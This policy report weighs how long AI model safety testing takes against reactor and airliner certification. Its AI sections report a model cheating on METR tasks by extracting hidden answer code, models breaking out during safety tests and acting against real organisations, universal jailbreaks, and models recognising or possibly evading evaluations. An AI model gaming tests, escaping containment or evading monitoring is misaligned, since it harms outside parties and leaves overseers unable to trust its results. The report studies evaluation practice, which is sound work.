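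In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, an agent must recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600.

For its public rankings, Epoch AI now allows seven days per attempt and runs each of 30 tasks three times, for a total of 90 attempts. A tester who could run them all at once would need at most seven days, but one limited to nine at a time could need 70. Being able to run more than 90 at once would not shorten the testing further, because an agent has to finish one step of a task before it can build on it.

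Testers could instead split the budget among many short attempts, but McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked least well on tasks where the agent builds up work in a persistent environment. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, shows why. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so thirty attempts of one million tokens each would probably all have failed. Faster chips or a model that needs fewer tokens would shorten a long run.

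Someone then has to check what the agent did. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

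METR considered none of the three figures robust. Testers need time to read the records and close the loopholes, because more runs of the same tasks would not have settled which attempts should count. They also need secure places to run the agents. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers can build stronger barriers before they receive a model, but building them after an escape would use up the testing window.

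### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an ability that a brief test would probably miss. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from its claimed source. It had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no existing system at risk.

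The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) pointed out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics, which suggests the long search mattered a great deal.

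Sixty hours would fit into a five-day testing window, but the testers would have had to choose HAWK from many possible targets, spend more than twice the cost of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs on that one problem, and persist after early failures. Anthropic's second result shows how easily they might have given up. When researchers asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, it first responded that the problem was too hard. It found an improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for new ideas.

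### Trials with human participants

An uplift study measures whether access to a model makes people better at a task, which benchmarks cannot measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a physical biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of their usual safeguards. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

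Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have given novices a modest advantage or no advantage.

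The result is uncertain partly because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More participants would have made the result more precise, but each would still have needed weeks to learn the techniques, grow cells and recover from mistakes.

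Testers can complete recruitment, ethics approval and safety training before they get the model, but they can do the laboratory work early only with an older model. Even during this trial, the participants' tools changed when GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Studies done entirely on a computer avoid the wait for cells to grow, but they can also be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants without a scientific background spread their written and multiple-choice tasks over two months.

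AISI proposed using human studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, then tracking that ability with automated tests. This is the best way to save time on later models, but it works only if the automated tests predict what people can do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues found that models with strong benchmark scores gave novices limited help in the laboratory. That gap could narrow as models improve or novices learn to use them better, so the relationship between scores and help measured in 2025 may not hold for long.

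### Attacking, repairing and retesting safeguards

Expert attackers look for ways around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and they can succeed quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got past its safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied.

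No fixed period of testing can show that a model's safeguards are secure, because experts who find nothing in six hours may find something in sixty. More attackers can try more approaches in the same time, and computers can do part of the search. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Ten thousand such chips could do that work in about 70 hours.

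Some discoveries depend on one expert seeing how two known weaknesses can be combined. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. Researchers then made them dangerous by combining them with a known way of hijacking AI agents.

Once testers report a flaw, the developer has to reproduce it, repair it and give them the repaired version. Adding testers cannot speed up this work. The ChatGPT Agent repair took a day, but OpenAI's work with AISI to test and improve safeguards against biological misuse ran from May to August 2025. AISI found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

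### Tests that a model may recognise

Testers also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that recognition can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it predicts that it is being watched, or badly because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Counting the times a model mentions a test can therefore badly understate how often it recognises one. Apollo found, according to Forkast, that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but the newer model may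 have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less.

Recognising a test can change what a model does, but it does not always. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests increased its covert misbehaviour, while inserting such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of openly available models in which similar changes had little or no effect. Testers therefore cannot assume that one model's result applies to the next.

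For a good experiment, testers need tasks that closely resemble real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI compared test scenarios with records of its own staff using a coding agent. Other researchers replay real conversations and let the new model continue them, a method that *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes. Testers can collect such material before they receive the model, but they need the model itself to find out how it reacts and then change the tests it recognizes as tests.

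This work had not been done when Apollo examined Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable.

More testing time alone may not be enough. METR warned that a future model could appear to behave better because training had taught it to evade monitoring. It said this was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because ruling it out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

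### What fits into 5 days, 30 days and 6 months

The following hypothetical schedule assumes that the testers have already built their benchmarks and secure test environments, and that they have enough staff and unrestricted access to the model. The durations are rough but consistent with AISI's estimates and Epoch AI's seven-day limit.

| Step in a 30-day window | Must wait for | Days needed | Ends on day |
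| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect the model and do trial runs | Access | 1 | 1 |
| Run automated benchmarks | Trial runs | 1 | 2 |
| Elicitation | Benchmarks | 10 | 12 |
| Long agent tasks | Elicitation | 7 | 19 |
| Check the results | Long agent tasks | 4 | 23 |
| Attack the safeguards | Trial runs | 10 | 11 |
| Developer repairs the flaws | Attack | 3 | 14 |
| Retest the safeguards | Repair | 5 | 19 |
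| Test-recognition experiments | Benchmarks | 14 | 16 |
| Write the report | All of the above | 4 | 27 |

The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, takes 27 days:

**Trial runs (1) → benchmarks (1) → elicitation (10) → long agent tasks (7) → checking (4) → report (4)**

The safeguard tests end on day 19, four days before the testers need the results for the report. If the retest reveals another serious flaw, a second round of repair and retesting takes eight more days, and the report is ready on day 31, one day late.

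A five-day window leaves room for a much thinner version:

**Trial runs (1) → benchmarks (1) → brief elicitation (1) → checking (1) → report (1)**

Experts could attack the safeguards on the second day and retest them on the fourth, if the developer fixed any flaws in between. A seven-day agent task would not fit. The testers could report what the model did with little help, but they would have weak grounds for concluding that it lacked a capability.

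Six months, or 26 weeks, is enough for an uplift study modelled on the 2025 laboratory trial. If the testers recruit participants and get ethics approval before they receive the model, the critical path is 14 weeks:

**Laboratory work (8 weeks) → analysis (4) → report (2)**

The shorter tests can run alongside the longer one. If the first trial is inconclusive, a second round of laboratory work and analysis brings the total to exactly 26 weeks, with no room for delay.

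### Working on an earlier version

Testers can begin most of this work on an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave both bodies access at various stages of development. How much time starting early saves depends on what changes in the model afterwards.

| Step | Useful work on an earlier version | What a late change to the model invalidates |
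| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Connecting the model and fixing faults | The scores, which testers can replace quickly |
| Elicitation | Finding effective prompts and tools | Confidence that they still bring out the model's best |
| Long agent tasks | A full rehearsal | The results, if its abilities may have changed |
| Uplift study | The whole trial | Any claim that the result sets an upper limit for the new version |
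| Safeguard attacks | Building a collection of attacks | Any finding that the safeguards held |
| Test recognition | Collecting realistic tasks and designing experiments | The measured rates and their effect on behaviour |
| Repair and retest | Repairing flaws that both versions share | The retest |

Some changes require testers to repeat only part of their work. If a developer changes only a filter outside the model, testers have to attack the safeguards again but can keep measurements of the model made without that filter. METR carried over much of its GPT-5 assessment to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it judged the newer model an incremental improvement, with no changes to its architecture, training incentives or tool access that would matter to the risks in question. Reusing results is a sensible way to save time, but the developer has to tell testers what has changed.

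Versions of the same model can also differ in capability. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The first failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The second completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, which no model had done before, so a report based only on the first version would have understated what the model could do.

In the 30-day schedule, testers who receive a changed model have to repeat at least the long agent tasks, the checking and the report, which together take 15 days. The developer would therefore have to stop changing the model by day 15. If the old prompts and tools no longer worked well, the testers would also have to repeat the ten days of elicitation, and the developer would have to stop by day 5.

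### How much AI tools can speed up testing

AI tools already do some of the testers' work. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI reported that CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in the agent itself. AISI has developed an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks.

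If such tools halved the time for trial runs, elicitation, checking and writing in the 30-day schedule, the path through the agent tasks would fall from 27 days to 17.5. The path through the safeguard tests would then be the longest, and the report would be ready after 20.5 days. If these four steps took no time, the attack, repair and retest would still take 18 days. Even if the safeguard work and the test-recognition experiments also took no time, the day of benchmarks and the seven days of agent tasks would remain. In the uplift study, halving the time for analysis and writing would cut the total only from 14 weeks to 11, because the participants would still need eight weeks in the laboratory. AI tools could also help a developer write a repair, but the developer would still have to decide whether to delay the launch to make one.

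Checking may be harder to speed up than the schedule allows for, because a more capable model can produce work that its testers do not understand. Mythos Preview took about a week to find its improved attack on the weakened AES cipher. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it from start to finish and see whether it recovered the key. Testers can save time by choosing tasks whose results they can check this way, but that works better for hacking than for judging whether a model behaves honestly when nobody is watching.

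## Spreading the cost of review over a product's working life

Even a thorough test of an AI model has a short useful life if the developer replaces the model a few months later. The approval of a reactor or an airliner can stay useful for decades. Accountants amortise a one-off cost by spreading it over the years or units that benefit from it, and two ratios do the same for a safety review:

time ratio = length of the review ÷ time the product stays in service

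cost ratio = cost of the review ÷ revenue from the product

Dividing the cost by the number of units sold gives a cost per unit, which is often easier to estimate.

### A reactor design

A reactor design certification has a fixed term, during which companies can cite it in applications to build plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally chose 15 years so that builders could gain experience with a design before its renewal. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) explains that 15 years proved too short, so staff and applicants were spending time on renewals that reflected no new experience. The agency estimates that a 40-year term will save it and the industry about $57 million by avoiding renewals.

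The Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed that the 40-year term took effect on 15 September 2025 for both existing and new certifications. The term still runs from the date of issue or last renewal. NuScale's first certification took effect on 21 February 2023 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2023), so it now lasts until 2063 instead of 2038.

The AP1000 is a better example for the ratios because companies have built it. Its original review and later amendment took 101 months in total, which is 56% of a 15-year term but 21% of a 40-year one. A US reactor's first licence runs for up to 40 years, and each renewal normally adds 20. By late 2025, the NRC had renewed the licences of 97 reactors and approved 13 second renewals. With two renewals, a plant could run for 80 years, and the AP1000's time ratio would fall to about 11%.

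The NRC charged about $55 million for the two reviews, or roughly $28 million for each of the two AP1000s operating in the United States, both at the Vogtle plant. If each reactor produces 1,100 megawatts, runs 90% of the time and sells its power for $50 per megawatt-hour, it would bring in about $430 million a year in revenue, enough to cover its share of the reviews in a little over three weeks.

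These ratios are low only if someone builds the design. The AP600 and System 80+ certifications expired because nobody applied to renew them, and nobody built an AP600. Its 90-month review was useful mainly as preparation for the AP1000.

A long certification term can also leave an old approval unexamined. An anonymous commenter told the NRC that renewals gave it regular opportunities to apply newer safety requirements, such as those on aircraft impact. The agency replied that it can amend a certification at any time, and that the AP1000's 2011 amendment had covered aircraft impact. The NRC therefore has the legal power to act without a renewal, but a renewal requires it to look at the design again even if no one has noticed a problem that would prompt an amendment.

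### An airliner

The FAA certified the 787 on 26 August 2011, 101 months after Boeing applied. That period equals 56% of the 15 years since, but much of it was development time. The 20 months from first flight to certification equal only 11%. Both percentages will keep falling for as long as Boeing makes the aircraft, and Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (2026) describes plans to increase production.

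The FAA spent 200,000 hours certifying the Boeing 787. At the NRC's full rate of $318 an hour, used here only as a stand-in, that time would cost about $64 million. Boeing has delivered more than 1,000 787s, so the cost is at most about $64,000 per aircraft, a tiny fraction of the price. The 787 has also carried more than a billion passengers, which works out at about 0.7 seconds of FAA time per passenger, not counting work on later versions or by Boeing's own authorised staff.

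### How quickly AI models come and go

The table lists the main models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released from 2025 to early December 2026. It leaves out small and specialised models, and models open only to vetted users. Launches on the same day count as one release, and a public preview counts as a launch. The second date is when the developer stopped, or plans to stop, serving the model through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. A single date means the developer has not announced an end date.

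Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and list of planned shutdowns, and Google's release notes. Google's latest dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, the launch date of GPT-6.2 from endoflife.date, and the end date of GPT-4.5 from VentureBeat.

| Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- |
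| 3.7 Sonnet: 24 Feb 2025 – 19 Feb 2026 | GPT-4.5: 27 Feb 2025 – mid-July 2025 | 2.0 Pro: 5 Feb 2025 – 9 Dec 2025 |
| Opus 4, Sonnet 4: 22 May 2025 – 15 June 2026 | GPT-4.1: 14 Apr 2025 – 14 Jan 2027 | 2.5 Pro: 25 Mar 2025 – 1 Dec 2026 |
| Opus 4.1: 5 Aug 2025 – 5 Aug 2026 | o3: 16 Apr 2025 – 11 Dec 2026 | 2.5 Flash: 17 Apr 2025 – 1 Dec 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.5: 29 Sept 2025 – 30 Nov 2026 | GPT-5: 7 Aug 2025 – 11 Dec 2026 | 3 Pro: 18 Nov 2025 – 9 Mar 2026 |
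| Opus 4.5: 24 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1: 13 Nov 2025 – 1 Apr 2027 | 3 Flash: 17 Dec 2025 |
| Opus 4.6: 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2: 11 Dec 2025 | 3.1 Pro: 19 Feb 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.6: 17 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.4: 5 Mar 2026 | 3.5 Flash: 19 May 2026 – 8 Oct 2026 |
| Opus 4.7: 16 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5: 24 Apr 2026 | 3.6 Flash: 21 July 2026 |
| Opus 4.8: 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.6: 9 July 2026 | 3.7 Flash: 13 Aug 2026 – 8 Oct 2026 |
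| Fable 5: 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 3 Sept 2026 | 3.8 Flash: 2 Sept 2026 |
| Sonnet 5: 30 June 2026 | GPT-6 Sol: 22 Sept 2026 | 4 Argon: 13 Oct 2026 – 15 Dec 2026 |
| Opus 5: 24 July 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 29 Sept 2026 | 4 Carbon: 10 Nov 2026 |
| Fable 5.1: 1 Sept 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: 17 Nov 2026 | 4 Hydrogen: 12 Nov 2026 |
| Opus 5.5: 22 Sept 2026 | | 4 Neon: 18 Nov 2026 |
| Sonnet 5.5: 28 Sept 2026 | | |
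| Fable 5.2: 9 Nov 2026 | | |

The median time between a developer's main model releases was 42 days, or six weeks. It was 42 days for Anthropic, about 50 for OpenAI and 29 for Google. These figures depend on which models count as main ones. Counting only Anthropic's most capable public line, Opus and then Fable, raises its median to about ten weeks.

The 16 releases with known end dates have a median time in service of about 12 months. This is probably too low, because most of the 2026 models are still available and only the short-lived ones have ended. Of the 16 releases from 2025, 13 have end dates, and the median is 427 days, or 14 months. Anthropic reports that it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. The shortest time in service in the table is 56 days, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

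A developer may remove a model from its consumer app much earlier. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after launch, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March as the date for GPT-5.1, four months after launch. But a developer cannot retire a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so the risks from an open-weight model can last much longer than its official support.

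A 30-day review of a model with a service life of 14 months has a time ratio of 7%, lower than the AP1000's. A six-month review would raise the ratio to 43%, and a 41-month review like NuScale's would last almost three times as long as the model's service life.

A 90-day review would match the AP1000's 21%, but at the median pace, the developer would have two more models ready to release before the review ended. The time between releases therefore limits a pre-launch review more than how long a model stays in service, at least while developers keep up this pace.

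### Why time is scarcer than money

At the NRC's full hourly rate, the hypothetical AI test of 2,400 reviewer hours would cost about $760,000. The 250,000 hours that the NRC spent on NuScale would cost about $80 million at the same rate, or $37 million at the reduced rate of $148 an hour that the agency introduced in October 2025 for some work on advanced reactors.

Developers do not usually publish revenue for individual models, but OpenAI reported that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. The company made seven main releases in the first 11 months of 2026. Reviewing each at $80 million would cost $560 million, less than 3% of that revenue. A large developer could afford this, but each release would still be delayed by months if its review had to finish before launch. Testers would benefit from the money only if someone charged developers for reviews, as the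 NRC charges its applicants.

The cost would matter more if developers also had to prepare evidence on the scale of a reactor application. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application. Seven applications at $500 million each would cost $3.5 billion, about a sixth of OpenAI's revenue at that rate. Even the $80 million could be too much for a small company or one that gives its models away.

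### Reusing a reactor review

Reviewers can save time and money by not repeating work that is still valid. The NRC took 18 months to review the construction permit for Hermes 1, a test reactor from Kairos Power, but only 10 months for Hermes 2. The second review also used 43% fewer resources than planned, partly because the NRC reused environmental information from the first.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also update an approval without starting again. In a single direct final rule, the NRC (2021) added Westinghouse's design changes to the AP1000 certification and extended it by five years. This procedure skips the separate proposal stage unless someone raises a significant objection.

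### When a changed aircraft needs a fresh look

For decades, aviation regulators have had to decide how much an aircraft design can change before it needs a new approval. Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that fitted a different engine had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the current standards. This was not a great burden while the standards changed slowly, but once they began to change faster, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for very extensive changes.

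Manufacturers could then keep amending old designs. When the FAA issued its rule on changed products in 2000, it noted in the Federal Register that some aircraft still in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. Each version might differ little from the one before, but the differences added up. The rule therefore applies the latest standards to significant changes, as far as practicable.

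Under the current regulation, a change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. The approval covers the whole altered aircraft, but the applicant does not have to prove again what is still valid after the change.

Small changes could add up in the same way for AI models. Suppose a regulator required a full review whenever a model scored at least 10% higher than its predecessor. Six successive improvements of 8% would never trigger a review, although the final model would score 59% higher than the original. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that had a full review.

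The aircraft rule still depends on people understanding what a change affects, which they did not fully do with the 737 MAX's flight-control function.

### Changes approved in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

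For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the retrained software to find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans, without raising more false alarms than before. If the retrained software fails either requirement, the company cannot release the update under the plan.

This works because the software has a narrow purpose and the company can find out which patients really had tumours. Some changes to a frontier model might be equally easy to define in advance. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing the model or its weights. An update like that might need only a short check.

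Other small changes need more testing. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images. The fix improved their ability to use a computer, and OpenAI advised customers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. A plan could require testers to repeat the relevant tests after a fix like this. But a newly trained model may have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, and the plan could not set a pass mark for it.

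### What could carry over between AI models

#### A family of models

Reviewers could run the slowest tests once for each model family and use shorter tests for later versions in that family. About 13 months passed between GPT-5 and GPT-6, and between Claude 4 and Claude 5, so a six-month laboratory trial of one family could finish before the next one was released.

A later version of a model can do something an earlier one could not, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. A finding that GPT-5 gave novices little help in a laboratory would not show that GPT-5.6 gave them equally little.

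Product names are also a poor guide to what has changed. Between May and October 2026, OpenAI offered five successive versions of a model under the name "chat-latest". From 15 December, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, so customers who tested Argon and keep requesting it will get a different model. An approval would have to identify the exact version it covers, including its safeguards.

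#### A safeguard system

Developers already reuse safeguards. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as do their 5.1 successors, so testers could measure each pair's abilities once and examine each set of safeguards separately. According to Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Fable 5 may pass requests in high-risk areas to the older Opus 4.8, so a review of Fable 5 has to cover how both models handle those requests.

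A safeguard that is good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in a thousand. That may be acceptable for a model whose answers are useless to an attacker, but not for a stronger model whose answers work. The stronger model might also decode disguised requests that the old filter misses.

#### A test method

If a regulator approved a set of hacking tests and the software for running them, testers could use them on every new model without debating the method each time. The approval would have to end once models solved nearly all the tasks or found ways to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. An approved method could also turn out to be too weak even for an unchanged model, as AISI's smaller token budget did.

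#### A developer's process

Developers' procedures probably change more slowly than their models, so approving a procedure could save the most review time. Reviewers could check whether a company has qualified testers, protects them from commercial pressure and lets them stop a launch. The FAA makes a similar judgement when it authorises a manufacturer's staff to do certification work.

Such staff can still miss a serious fault, as Boeing's did with the 787's battery. A sound process makes a developer's results more credible, but it does not show what a particular model can do. It may be most useful for helping reviewers decide which of the developer's tests to repeat.

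## Starting the review before the application

A regulator can judge a developer's methods before there is a product to submit. The NRC has encouraged this since 1986, when it published a policy statement inviting companies with advanced reactor designs to discuss licensing problems before they applied. Pre-application engagement can shorten the formal review, but the official review time doesn't include the years both sides spend working before the application.

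### What the early tools settle

A reactor company usually starts by sending the NRC a letter of intent. According to the agency's *Pre-application Process*, staff then create a project number and start charging for their time, so a company can pay fees for years before its review officially begins.

| Tool | What NRC staff do | What it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting | Hear about the design and discuss problems | Nothing formally |
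| White paper | Give observations on a proposal | Nothing formally |
| Topical report | Write a safety evaluation of one critical technical issue | That issue, on stated conditions |
| Audit | Examine the company's underlying documents, such as its risk assessment | Nothing formally, but staff can point out problems early |
| Readiness assessment | Read the draft application and look for gaps | What the company should fix before applying |

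A company can submit a white paper to get advice from the NRC's staff, or a topical report to seek approval. The NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports* gives three to four months and 100 to 150 hours as typical for a white paper. The staff's answer is not an official position, and the company cannot cite it later as approval. If a topical report is approved and the later application meets all the conditions in the safety evaluation, the staff do not review the subject again (NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports*). TerraPower, for example, submitted topical reports on volcanic hazards and on estimating the radioactive material an accident could release.

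A readiness assessment does not decide whether the NRC will accept the application. Utility Dive reported that in November 2022 the staff found several "challenging and/or significant issues" in NuScale's draft application for its second reactor design, including missing information about the reactor core. NuScale said it would address the comments in the final version.

The NRC's staff draft *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021) offered faster reviews to companies that completed the whole recommended programme of pre-application work. The staff would set a schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one, and might finish the acceptance review in two weeks instead of two months. The company also had to answer questions on time and avoid significant changes to the design. Since October 2025, some pre-application work has qualified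 for the NRC's reduced hourly rate, according to TerraPower.

The FAA's issue papers, certification plans and familiarisation briefings serve a similar purpose. In the briefings, a manufacturer's engineers explain the design so that the agency can spot novel features and assign the right specialists. Much of this work happens after the application, so the 787's 101 months include work that a reactor company would do before applying.

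### NuScale's eight years

NuScale was meeting with the NRC by July 2008 and applied at the end of 2016. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts this as eight years, during which the company paid $12 million in NRC fees. *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021) gives the period as "over ten years", but the 2008 meeting it cites supports the lower figure.

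At $265 an hour, $12 million would pay for about 45,000 hours, or roughly three full-time reviewers throughout the period. The early work lasted more than twice as long as the formal review but, by this estimate, took less than a fifth as many reviewer hours.

NuScale's early talks with the NRC settled some questions. In 2012 NuScale sent the NRC an analysis of where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the rules, and it used topical reports to get decisions on novel features. NRC staff later recommended both practices to other applicants. But the talks did not prevent the trouble with the emergency valves, which NuScale had not fully described in its first meetings.

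Gilbert and colleagues, writing for a group that promotes advanced reactors, concluded that the early work had not shortened the review, because the staff still took the full 41 months they had said such a review would take. NuScale also received more than 1,500 formal questions, far fewer than earlier applicants received, though the NRC had become stricter about which questions its staff could send.

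How much time NuScale's early work saved depends on how long the review would have taken without it. If the review would have taken 69 months, as it did for the AP600, another reactor with unfamiliar passive cooling, the early work saved 28 months. If the review would have met the 42-month target anyway, the early work saved almost no time.

Gilbert and colleagues also write that early talks can achieve little because companies often present their designs and get few comments back. By contrast, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission mark up draft environmental reports for liquefied gas terminals, so applicants know what to fix before they file.

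### A refusal that may have saved time

NRC staff rejected KHNP's first application for the APR1400 as incomplete. They then carried out a pre-application audit and held extensive discussions with the company. They accepted the second application more than 14 months after rejecting the first.

That delay is about a third of the planned 42-month review, but it was probably worthwhile. The NRC had accepted the US EPR and US-APWR applications under its older, looser standard, and neither design had been certified seven years later. The APR1400 review was still on schedule after its first year, although KHNP had begun to have trouble answering questions on time. The audit was only part of the reason, because the APR1400 is based on the System 80+, which the NRC had already certified.

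Across earlier reactors, longer contact before the application did not reliably lead to a shorter review:

| Design | Contact before the application | Safety review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP1000 | Several months | 27 months |
| US-APWR | 18 months | Unfinished after seven years |
| US EPR | About three years | Suspended after seven years |
| ESBWR | 40 months | 63 months |
| NuScale's first design | 101 months | 41 months |

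Talks before an application can settle only what the designer has already decided and what the reviewers think to ask about. Westinghouse and the NRC used their few months of early talks to work out which findings about the AP600 still held for the AP1000. Mitsubishi submitted 12 topical reports before applying for the US-APWR, but later changed its computer code and its earthquake calculations. When the NRC staff accepted Areva's application for the US EPR, they warned of three technical areas that could cause delays, but these did not include the digital control system, which became the hardest problem.

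### The 2026 permits, counted from first contact

TerraPower, X-energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) all dealt with the NRC for years before their short reviews.

| Project | First known contact | Before application (months) | Application to decision (months) | Total (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer | July 2020 | 44 | 23 | 67 |
| X-energy and Dow, Long Mott | 2018 | 75–87 | 19 | 94–106 |
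| TVA, Clinch River | 2019 or earlier, about the site | At least 64 | 16 | At least 80 |
| NuScale's first design, to certification | July 2008 | 101 | 74 | 175 |

The starting dates are approximate. TerraPower's comes from the date code in the earliest document number on a list the NRC published. In TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit*, its chief executive says the company worked with NRC staff for "over 4 years", which better fits a start in June 2021, when the company sent the agency its engagement plan. X-energy's date comes from the American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. TVA's is only a lower limit, based on the year it received an early site permit. The NRC later assessed the readiness of TVA's draft application and commented on individual sections (NRC's *TVA Clinch River Construction Permit (CP)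 Application Readiness Assessment Observations*).

TerraPower was designing its reactor for much of the 67 months, so these totals do not measure the NRC's review time alone. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) describes five years of engineering and a million staff hours of preparation.

#### What TerraPower gained

TerraPower met with the NRC more than 60 times before applying (Wilson, 2026, *Advanced Reactor Landscape*). It also submitted six white papers, and the NRC eventually approved 15 of its topical reports. At the NRC's typical rate, the six white papers would have taken 600 to 900 hours of staff time. The topical reports needed full safety evaluations, so they probably took much more.

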